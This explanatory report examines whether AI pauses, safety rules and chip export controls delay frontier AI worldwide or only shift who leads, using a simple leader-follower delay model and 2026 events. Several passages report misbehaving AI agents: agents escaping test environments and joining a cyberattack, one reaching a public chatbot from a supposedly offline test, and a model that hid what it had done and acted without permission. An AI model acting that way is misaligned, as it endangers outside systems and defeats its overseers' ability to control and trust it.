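# Whether brakes on AI delay the global frontier or only shift who leads

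## The question and the main answers to it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and their closest foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are Chinese. Sometimes a company's decision to wait, a safety law or a government ban on chip sales slows some of these developers but not the rest. This may delay advanced AI everywhere, or the slowed developers may only lose their lead while others build the same thing at about the same time.

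The dispute over which of these happens became prominent in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Three days later the Speaker of the US House of Representatives ruled out a moratorium because of China.

The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer in the world has reached at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and those behind are followers. The lag is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. A brake is any rule, export limit or voluntary decision that slows some AI developers. Leakage is development that continues or grows elsewhere because a brake slowed it in one place.

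An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model does well. The computing power for this, called compute, comes from specialised chips, and developers also need it to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. Many leading companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model, but anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Distillation means training a model on a large number of outputs from a stronger one, which a developer can do without access to the stronger model's weights.

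### What a brake can change

There are four kinds of brakes on AI. The first is a voluntary pause by a company. Anthropic discussed such a pause in June 2026, alongside *When AI builds itself*, its paper on AI systems that design their own successors, but did not call for one (Quartz, 2026). The second is national regulation. That same month, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. The third is local regulation, which applies to developers in one state or city. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2025), describes California's SB 53 and similar bills, which would require the largest companies to disclose a safety policy, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and report any that can to the government. The fourth is export controls, US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips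 and chip-making machines, chiefly to China. Export controls slow followers abroad, while an American pause or safety law mostly slows the leaders.

A brake on AI can delay when a capability first exists, change who has it first, or do both. Suppose the leader would reach some capability in January 2028 and the nearest follower, working independently, would reach it in July. If a brake delays the leader by three months, the capability arrives in April and the leader still has it first. If the brake delays the leader by a year, the follower gets there first in July, so the capability arrives six months late and the follower takes the lead. If a second company were only a week behind the leader, a pause by the leader alone would delay the capability by at most a week, and the second company would take the lead if the pause lasted longer than that.

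A brake can also leave both the frontier date and the leader unchanged. If a chip limit holds the follower back until 2029, the date is still January 2028 and the same developer is still in front, but the lag is longer. The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models from sale in June 2026 probably had little effect on either the date or the leader, because the models already existed.

The example rests on two assumptions: that the follower does not speed up when the leader slows, and that it can advance without the leader. People who disagree about brakes often disagree about one of these assumptions.

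### Four answers

House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that brakes on AI would shift the lead to China. He told reporters on 15 September that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He objected to compulsion, saying that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to.

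Other critics objected even to the voluntary version. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that one can win either by owning the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by being the first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Leavy thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Inspections and release tests assume that a model's owner can recall it, which is impossible when anyone may download the weights.

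Many people who want to slow AI down accept part of this reasoning. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted, as quoted in Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement based on the same premise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes that premise as saying no single company or country can slow things down alone. Johnson concludes that there should be no moratorium, while the employees conclude that several countries must develop the means to slow down together.

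*America First*, an essay published on Substack in mid-2026, challenges that shared premise. It starts from a tension between two beliefs common among American AI companies and officials. One is that the United States cannot slow down without a deal with China, because China would overtake it. The other is that Chinese developers have come as far as they have by borrowing from public American models. But if Chinese progress is "indexed to US progress", as the writer puts it, then slowing American models might slow AI progress worldwide, even without a treaty. A developer that races to keep up with the leader may still be unable to take the lead when the leader slows down.

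The writer admits to having little evidence for this beyond "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough estimate of how much of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, derives from American models. Chinese teams have also pioneered techniques that American companies later adopted, which weakens any account in which ideas flow only one way. The writer therefore ends by asking for a measurement of how much of any release from outside the United States derives from public American capabilities.

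It also suggests that American companies could keep their lead by slowing public releases while continuing internal work at closer to full speed. This differs from the main proposal because a model that a company keeps to itself still advances the frontier. Slowing only releases would delay customers' and imitators' access to new models, but might hardly delay the models' development.

Amodei's position is between Johnson's and that of *America First*. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He suggested that America build a lead first. With a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months of it making their systems safe.

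By September 2026, Amodei thought it was time to pace frontier AI development, which means deliberately running it below full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what people intend) and install safeguards, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

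The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can verify safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
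3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry had not decided whether "paced" meant limits on what models can do, on how companies allocate computing power, or on how they divide resources between selling current models and developing new ones. They add that antitrust law might hinder any agreement between competitors.

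Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". So in the same essay, he asks American companies to slow down and Washington to slow Chinese ones. He wants Washington to deny China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

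Four months earlier, Anthropic had set out how to lengthen the lead. In its *2028* paper, the company put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and claimed that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies acted quickly to close the routes by which Chinese developers still obtain American chips and to stop them from distilling American models. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, policymakers have done these things, and China does not get the equivalent of that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, they have not, Chinese models trail by a few months, and close competition pushes companies on both sides to release products with less care. The paper does not propose using a longer lead to go slower, but its figures suggest why Amodei cares so much about chips. He would like an extra year or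 two, which a lead of 12 to 24 months might allow but a lead of several months would not.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". It instead proposes legislation with speed limits meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

Alexander argued in November 2025 that the fear of losing the lead is out of proportion to the rules people actually propose. The United States then had about ten times China's compute, which Alexander takes to be a lead of one to two years. Testing models for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the perhaps $25 billion or more needed to train the next major model. People at AI companies told Alexander that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1% of the cost of training. A next round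 of rules, with outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. An American model that would have used ten times the compute of China's best would then use about 9.8 times as much. If the lead in time is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, Alexander's estimate implies that the rules would shorten it by roughly three to six days.

Selling China advanced chips would matter far more by the same measure, since it could cut America's compute advantage to about twofold. Alexander adds that safety rules might even help the leader, because secure data centres keep out spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

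Alexander defends particular rules on testing and disclosure, and grants that far stricter ones could slow American AI substantially. Alexander also worries about laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which burdens the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, and notes that most people who discuss halting AI development entirely want China to stop too. Johnson's warning about a moratorium and Alexander's reassurance about testing and disclosure could therefore both be right.

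Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. Alexander thinks the American lead is too large for modest rules to endanger, while Abiri, a law professor, thinks leads in AI are too brief to be worth giving up rules for. Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country gains security by dropping safety oversight to win the race. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. On this account, deregulation gives a country an advantage that rivals soon erase, and leaves every country with less protection.

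### Where the answers part

Johnson and *America First* disagree about whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier without American developers ahead of them. If they could, an American slowdown longer than their lag would give them the lead, but if they depend on new American models, they would slow down too. The answer depends partly on what they take from American developers. Open-weight models and published methods would remain available after a slowdown, but Chinese developers could not keep advancing through distillation without newer models to distil.

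*America First* and Anthropic conflict in a less obvious way. An American slowdown would spread to China through copying, which Anthropic wants to stop. If Anthropic succeeded, Chinese developers might fall further behind, but their progress would also depend less on what American companies did next. The United States could then slow down for longer before losing its lead, but doing so would have less effect on the pace of the rest of the world.

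Anthropic's hope of a longer lead also depends on chip controls working. The controls may fail if Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them in other countries, or if scarcity pushes them to develop methods that need fewer chips. The shrinking performance gap that Abiri describes is a reason to doubt the controls, but Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes a lot of compute.

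The size of the brake also matters. A 1% rise in training costs is a much smaller brake than a year's moratorium, but even a cheap rule could matter more than its cost suggests if it led companies to move away or withhold products. The last disagreement is about what China would do. Beijing rejected the September call to slow down, but Singer thinks its position may well change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

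## How to calculate the worldwide delay from a brake

Johnson and *America First* disagree about what a follower would do if the leader stopped. A simple model, made for this report, shows how much the worldwide delay depends on the follower's response. It is much cruder than the published models compared with it below.

### A leader that halts

Measure progress in months of the leader's normal pace, so that a leader at normal speed makes one month of progress per month and a developer at half that speed makes half a month. The model needs four quantities:

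- **P**: how many months the leader halts.
- **G**: how far behind the follower is when the halt begins, in months of progress.
- **c**: the follower's speed while it repeats work that the leader has already done.
- **r**: the follower's speed once nobody is ahead of it.

The follower has two speeds because repeating something is usually easier than doing it first. A follower can read the leader's published methods and train on its models' outputs, but it has nothing to copy for a capability that nobody has reached. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also distinguishes catching up with the frontier from passing it, and notes that a technique that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. A follower with little compute might therefore catch up by copying and then advance slowly.

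While the leader stands still, the follower needs G/c months to draw level. If the halt ends by then, nobody has moved the frontier in the meantime, and the worldwide delay D is as long as the halt:

D = P, if P is at most G/c

If the halt lasts longer, the follower pushes the frontier forward at speed r for the remaining P − G/c months. The leader would have made P months of progress over the whole period, so the delay is P minus what the follower achieved:

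D = P − r(P − G/c), if P is more than G/c

The leakage rate is the share of the leader's delay that development elsewhere undoes, or 1 − D/P.

This example uses G = 7, since Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It sets c = 1, which means the follower keeps its usual speed. A plausible middle value for r is 0.5, since Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company's extra compute may make its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's at equal capability. The table gives the worldwide delay, with the leakage rate in brackets.

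| Length of halt | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | Ahead when the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months (0%) | 6 months (0%) | 6 months (0%) | The leader, by 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months (0%) | 9.5 months (21%) | 7 months (42%) | The follower, or neither if r = 0 |
| 36 months | 36 months (0%) | 21.5 months (40%) | 7 months (81%) | The follower, or neither if r = 0 |

In the 12-month halt with r = 0.5, the follower catches up after seven months and spends the remaining five advancing the frontier. At half speed, it makes 2.5 months of progress in that time, so it ends the halt 2.5 months ahead of the old leader. The frontier is still 9.5 months behind where it would have been without the halt. This would be a failure to someone who cares mainly about who leads, but mostly a success to someone who wants more time before advanced AI arrives.

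The leader loses its lead after G/c months for any r above zero, so r has little effect on who is in front, but it greatly affects how long the world is delayed. As a halt gets longer, the leakage rate climbs towards r but never reaches it. With r = 1, the follower fully replaces the leader, and a ten-year halt would delay the world by only seven months.

The formula also assumes that the leader can restart at once from the follower's new frontier. This is reasonable if the follower publishes its weights and methods. If it keeps them secret, the leader has to resume from where it stopped. After the 12-month halt it would be 2.5 months behind, gain half a month on the follower every month, and retake the lead five months later. Every capability beyond that point would arrive the full 12 months late. So when r is below 1, a secretive follower undoes less of the delay than an open one.

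### How copying links the two speeds

The assumption that c = 1 may be too generous to the follower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation, puts the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it would have no new American models or algorithms to copy. These figures imply that c is between one third and two thirds.

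The closest published model to the one above explains why c might fall in this way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the follower's progress into its own research and "diffusion", meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it shrinks as the follower approaches a halted leader. The follower starts at its usual speed and slows until only its own research is left. With constant research speed, the time it needs to catch up is

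T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

where G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes per month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan can then calculate the follower's dependence on the leader from a catch-up time. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion must account for 94% of the follower's progress with a lead of four months, 80% with a lead of six, and 58% with a lead of eight. So c and r are not independent. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader would catch up slowly and then move at only a fifth of its former speed.

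In Gan's main scenario, where progress accelerates, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. With that figure and a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives a frontier delay of about 33 months for a 36-month halt, compared with 21.5 in the table. But Gan took the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which estimated it by judgement rather than measurement. Parrack's compute-based figure implies an r about four times as high.

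### A leader that slows down

Under pacing, the leader keeps moving at a reduced speed s. The follower closes the gap at c − s and draws level after G/(c − s) months, or never if s is at least c. Once level, it can pull ahead only if its independent speed, r, is greater than s. Otherwise there is no leakage.

A slowdown lasting P months costs the leader (1 − s)P months of progress. If the follower draws level before the end and r is greater than s, the worldwide delay is

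D = (1 − s)P − (r − s)(P − G/(c − s))

Suppose the leader runs at half speed for two years, so it loses 12 months of progress, the same as in a one-year halt. With G = 7 and c = 1, the follower draws level after 14 months. With r = 0.5 it cannot pass, so the world is delayed by the full 12 months and the old leader is still level at the end. The one-year halt delayed the world by 9.5 months, and the leader lost its lead. With r = 0.8, the two-year slowdown still delays the world more than the halt would, by 9 months instead of 8.

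Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead is exactly right for a complete halt with c = 1. It can be too strict for a gradual slowdown, since the leader in the example starts with a seven-month lead and gives up 12 months of progress without falling behind.

Gan derives the same threshold, in which the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. Because Gan assumes that the follower's research is slow and that extra compute brings diminishing returns, the leader can stay ahead by spending 0.86% of its compute on research into new capabilities, compared with the 50% it normally spends. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

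However, a leader close to that minimum would have almost no room for error. As its lead shrinks, so does the length of any complete pause it could take later, even if it never loses first place. In Gan's scenario, a leader with a research share of 0.85% reaches the final milestone after 47 months, just as the follower catches up.

### A brake on the follower

Export controls lower the follower's speeds, c and r, but not the leader's, so they lengthen the lead without directly delaying the frontier. If a chip limit halves the follower's speed for a year, the leader makes 12 months of progress and the follower makes six. The lead grows from seven months to 13, and every new capability still arrives on its original date.

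The longer lead matters if the leader brakes later. With a 13-month lead (G = 13), a 12-month halt delays the whole world by 12 months and leaves the leader a month ahead, even if the follower has returned to full speed. With the original seven-month lead, the same halt leaked 21% and put the follower in front.

Gan compares ways to gain this extra time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at the leading companies, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as hardware limits might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan does not model what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

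### Leaders and followers in economics

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which two firms advance their technology one step at a time. The more a firm spends on research, the sooner it can expect to take the next step. A firm that is behind also has some chance of catching up by copying, even if it spends nothing. That chance disappears once the firms are level, and the follower in the delay calculation has two speeds for the same reason.

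By contrast, these firms choose how much research to do. When competition is fierce, two level firms earn little, so each does more research to get ahead. A firm that is behind does less, since catching up would only lead to the same price war. A follower may therefore speed up when it draws level. In the extreme case, with no copying and no collusion on prices, the model's formulas imply that a level firm innovates at about 2.4 times the rate of one that is behind. That would make r larger than c, the reverse of Gan's result.

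Aghion and colleagues tested their model's predictions against the patents of 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. As predicted, innovation first rose with competition and then fell, and more competitive industries had wider technological gaps between firms. But British manufacturers' patents are only indirect evidence about AI companies, and the model assumes that two level firms are both free to respond to each other, whereas a halted leader can't respond.

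The model also conflicts with the claim that a brake on the follower does not affect the frontier. A leader that is one step ahead does no research, because Aghion and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that if it advanced, the follower would automatically copy its previous step. The frontier therefore moves only when the firms are level, so anything that keeps the follower behind for longer also delays the frontier. In an earlier, less extreme model by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001), a little imitation almost always raises growth because it brings firms level more often, but too much imitation lowers growth.

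Export controls or a crackdown on distillation could thus slow American companies a little by removing pressure from competitors that trail them. The effect is probably small as long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely with each other.

### What the simple model leaves out

The follower's speeds are fixed in the formula, but its government or investors may react to the brake. If they see a chance to lead and speed it up by 50%, so that c = 1.5 and r = 0.75, a 12-month halt delays the world by 6.5 months instead of 9.5. The follower may instead slow down. AI Futures Project suggests that China might copy an American brake because it too wants AI development to be safe. If the follower stopped at the same time for just as long, the world would be delayed by the full length of the halt.

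*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice as a game between a leading state and a trailing state. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less, and when neither side is sure that anyone can build superintelligence. If both are confident that they can build it and neither fears a catastrophe much, the trailing state becomes desperate and both race.

During a halt, companies could also generate training data for later use or keep installing chips. AI Futures Project calls such idle compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause a very fast burst of progress when a long international agreement breaks down.

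In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months whether or not the leader uses it for research. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it first pauses for 36 months, it gets there at month 39.6, which is 21.6 months late. The follower passes the frozen frontier during the pause, but the leader restarts from its old level with far more compute and still finishes first. By the same equations, a 12-month pause would delay the final milestone by about five months. The worldwide delay is shorter than the pause because the leader's own compute keeps growing, not because of leakage. Gan assumes this growth, but a company barred from training new models might buy fewer chips.

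When there are several followers, the worldwide delay depends on which one is furthest along when the halt ends, and that may not be the one that started closest to the leader. A developer ten months behind with r = 0.9 overtakes one seven months behind with r = 0.5 if the halt lasts long enough. Followers can also learn from each other, so once one passes the old frontier, the rest have something new to copy.

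Finally, a month of progress is a poor unit when AI speeds up AI research, because the capability gained each month grows. Gan's leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second, so a six-month lag is a small capability gap at the beginning and a very large one near the end. A follower that passed a halted leader would also have better AI for its research, and its speed r could rise the longer it stayed in front.

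## When one company stops and its rivals do not

The smallest brake stops one company while its rivals in the same country continue. In the formula for delay, much depends on how far behind the next developer is, and the leading American companies are very close together. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A halt by either company alone would therefore hardly delay the frontier.

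### The replacement argument

The delay could be even smaller, because a halted company frees resources that its rivals can use. Customers who want the best model take their money elsewhere, and so do investors. Researchers who want to work at the frontier change employers and take their knowledge with them. Once the company's contracts run out, data-centre owners can rent the chips to other developers.

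If three equal companies share the available compute and one leaves for good, the other two could split its chips, giving each 1.5 times as much compute as before. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed. At that rate of return, the remaining companies would work about 1.2 times as fast, and the halt could make advanced AI arrive sooner.

That is an extreme case. The remaining companies would also lose a source of ideas, and they may have little spare compute for new customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of compute gets revenue from a rival's customers quickly but has to wait for more chips, and serving those customers leaves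 fewer chips for research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop regardless of what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* Anthropic adopted in 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, the company published a new version without that promise.

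Anthropic gave a version of the replacement argument as its reason. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

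Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

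In the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The first case is that Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own safeguards do not yet match theirs.

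A pause by a company with a clear lead is also the most likely to delay the frontier. But neither promise covers a near tie with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. A pause would delay the frontier least in that situation, which is also where an unconditional promise would have made the most difference to Anthropic's own behaviour.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also reports a worry that if Anthropic can't make the commitment, other companies will see no reason to make it. Each company can argue that rivals would take its place if it stopped, and this argument can keep all of them going even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic answers that it now promises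 only what it can achieve alone and pushes for the rest as rules for the whole industry.

### Four interruptions in 2026

Between June and October 2026, one government order and three decisions by OpenAI interrupted the work or sales of a leading company. These interruptions are the closest thing to natural experiments on the replacement argument.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's account of the episode, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), notes that OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. The order is therefore not a clear example of one company stopping while its rivals carried on. It also did not stop research, since withdrawing a product costs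 a company revenue but its researchers can keep working on the next one.

OpenAI's first pause did affect research. In July, thousands of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and paused training for two weeks late that month, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models meant for release.

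Some work stopped for longer. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many experiments with the unreleased Astra model were on hold until more secure systems were ready. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, which held the record on Epoch's index until Fable 5.2 took it.

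The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute being monitored. If a company monitored all of its research this way, Parrack's ratio implies that the research would be about 9% slower, losing about a month every year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its compute.

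The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a supposedly offline test sent questions to a public chatbot through an internet address lookup service that OpenAI had failed to block properly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT stayed available to the public, but OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and begin a new one, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026). The lost work may have delayed OpenAI more than the pause itself. Anthropic published its report on the abilities and risks of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same month.

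On 28 September, during this second pause, OpenAI called off its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could do more difficult tasks without help than its predecessors. But it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

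OpenAI moved on to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a week after Anthropic took first place on the index. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have beaten the existing record, the public waited up to about a month longer for a better model and got it from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. The frontier itself was not delayed, because OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whether the frontier slowed down

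Epoch's index shows no sign of a slowdown. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen by two or three points between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, but it rose by five, from 169 to 174. OpenAI's own best score rose by about as much between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the progress didn't come only from rivals making up for a company that had fallen behind.

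This is weak evidence that the pauses caused no delay. Together they lasted about 25 days, in which the index normally rises by one point. Even if every developer had stopped for that long, a one-point gap would be hard to notice in a record that can jump five points with a single release. The index also scores models after their release, so a run that OpenAI postponed in August might affect a score only months later. Nobody knows how fast the record would have risen without the pauses.

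When several companies are nearly level, it is also hard to tell from the record whether any one of them was delayed. Anthropic could have lost a month in the autumn without changing the date of the next record by more than about a week, because OpenAI matched its score so soon. A delay would be easier to see in each company's own series of models, but a few releases a year are too sparse to reveal a two-week interruption.

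Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks and taken little or no extra time overall. A pause that prevents a worse accident could even leave the company further ahead than carrying on would have.

Such short stops also could not test whether customers, investors and staff would move to rivals. Few researchers change jobs over a two-week pause, and OpenAI kept its chips and its paying users. A company that stopped for a year would have much more trouble keeping them. The 2026 pauses may therefore have delayed the frontier by an amount too small to detect, and they may also understate how much of a longer delay rivals would undo.

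### When rivals follow

Amodei thinks that a company can lead its rivals to adopt responsible practices by example, whereas the replacement argument assumes that they carry on as before or speed up. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

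Rivals have followed Anthropic's lead in one well-documented case. Within a few months of its first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. But publishing a safety policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research, and Anthropic has since dropped the part of its policy that might have made it stop.

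The summer of 2026 is a closer test. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By 2 September, Anthropic had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). 北京商报 reported that it also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and Amodei published the proposal to pace the frontier.

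Both companies had reasons of their own, although the order of events looks like imitation. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases where its models got out of the test environment and reached real systems. It might have paused some training even if OpenAI had said nothing.

The date a capability arrives depends more on how many companies stop than on why they stop. If the two leaders pause together, the delay depends on their lead over the third company rather than on the week or so between them. Each further company that joins can lengthen the delay, but one that refuses can undo much of it. Leicht makes a similar point about safety, arguing that if a single major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk" (Leicht and Singer).

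Amodei admits that being in front gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy leads others to copy its safety practices and also to race harder towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race, because even Anthropic's fall far short of what superintelligence would require. If so, a company that stays at the frontier to set a good example may bring forward the systems it wants more time to prepare for.

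OpenAI does not want to rely on leading by example either. In a post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a company that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors. They proposed common limits on capability and would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before going past each one. They did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would show that its safeguards work.

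## Whether a follower could carry the frontier forward

If all the leading American companies slowed down together, the next developer in line would be Chinese. Researchers have often measured how far Chinese developers trail American ones, but they have never observed a Chinese developer in the lead, because every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States.

### How far behind Chinese models are

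The Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, but Epoch AI puts the smallest gap at four months and the largest at 14. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in its data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had about 145 points. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April of that year, which put China at least roughly eight months behind, although the two-point difference could be measurement error.

The gap seemed to shrink on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). All three American models were less than two months old. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Kimi K3 third.

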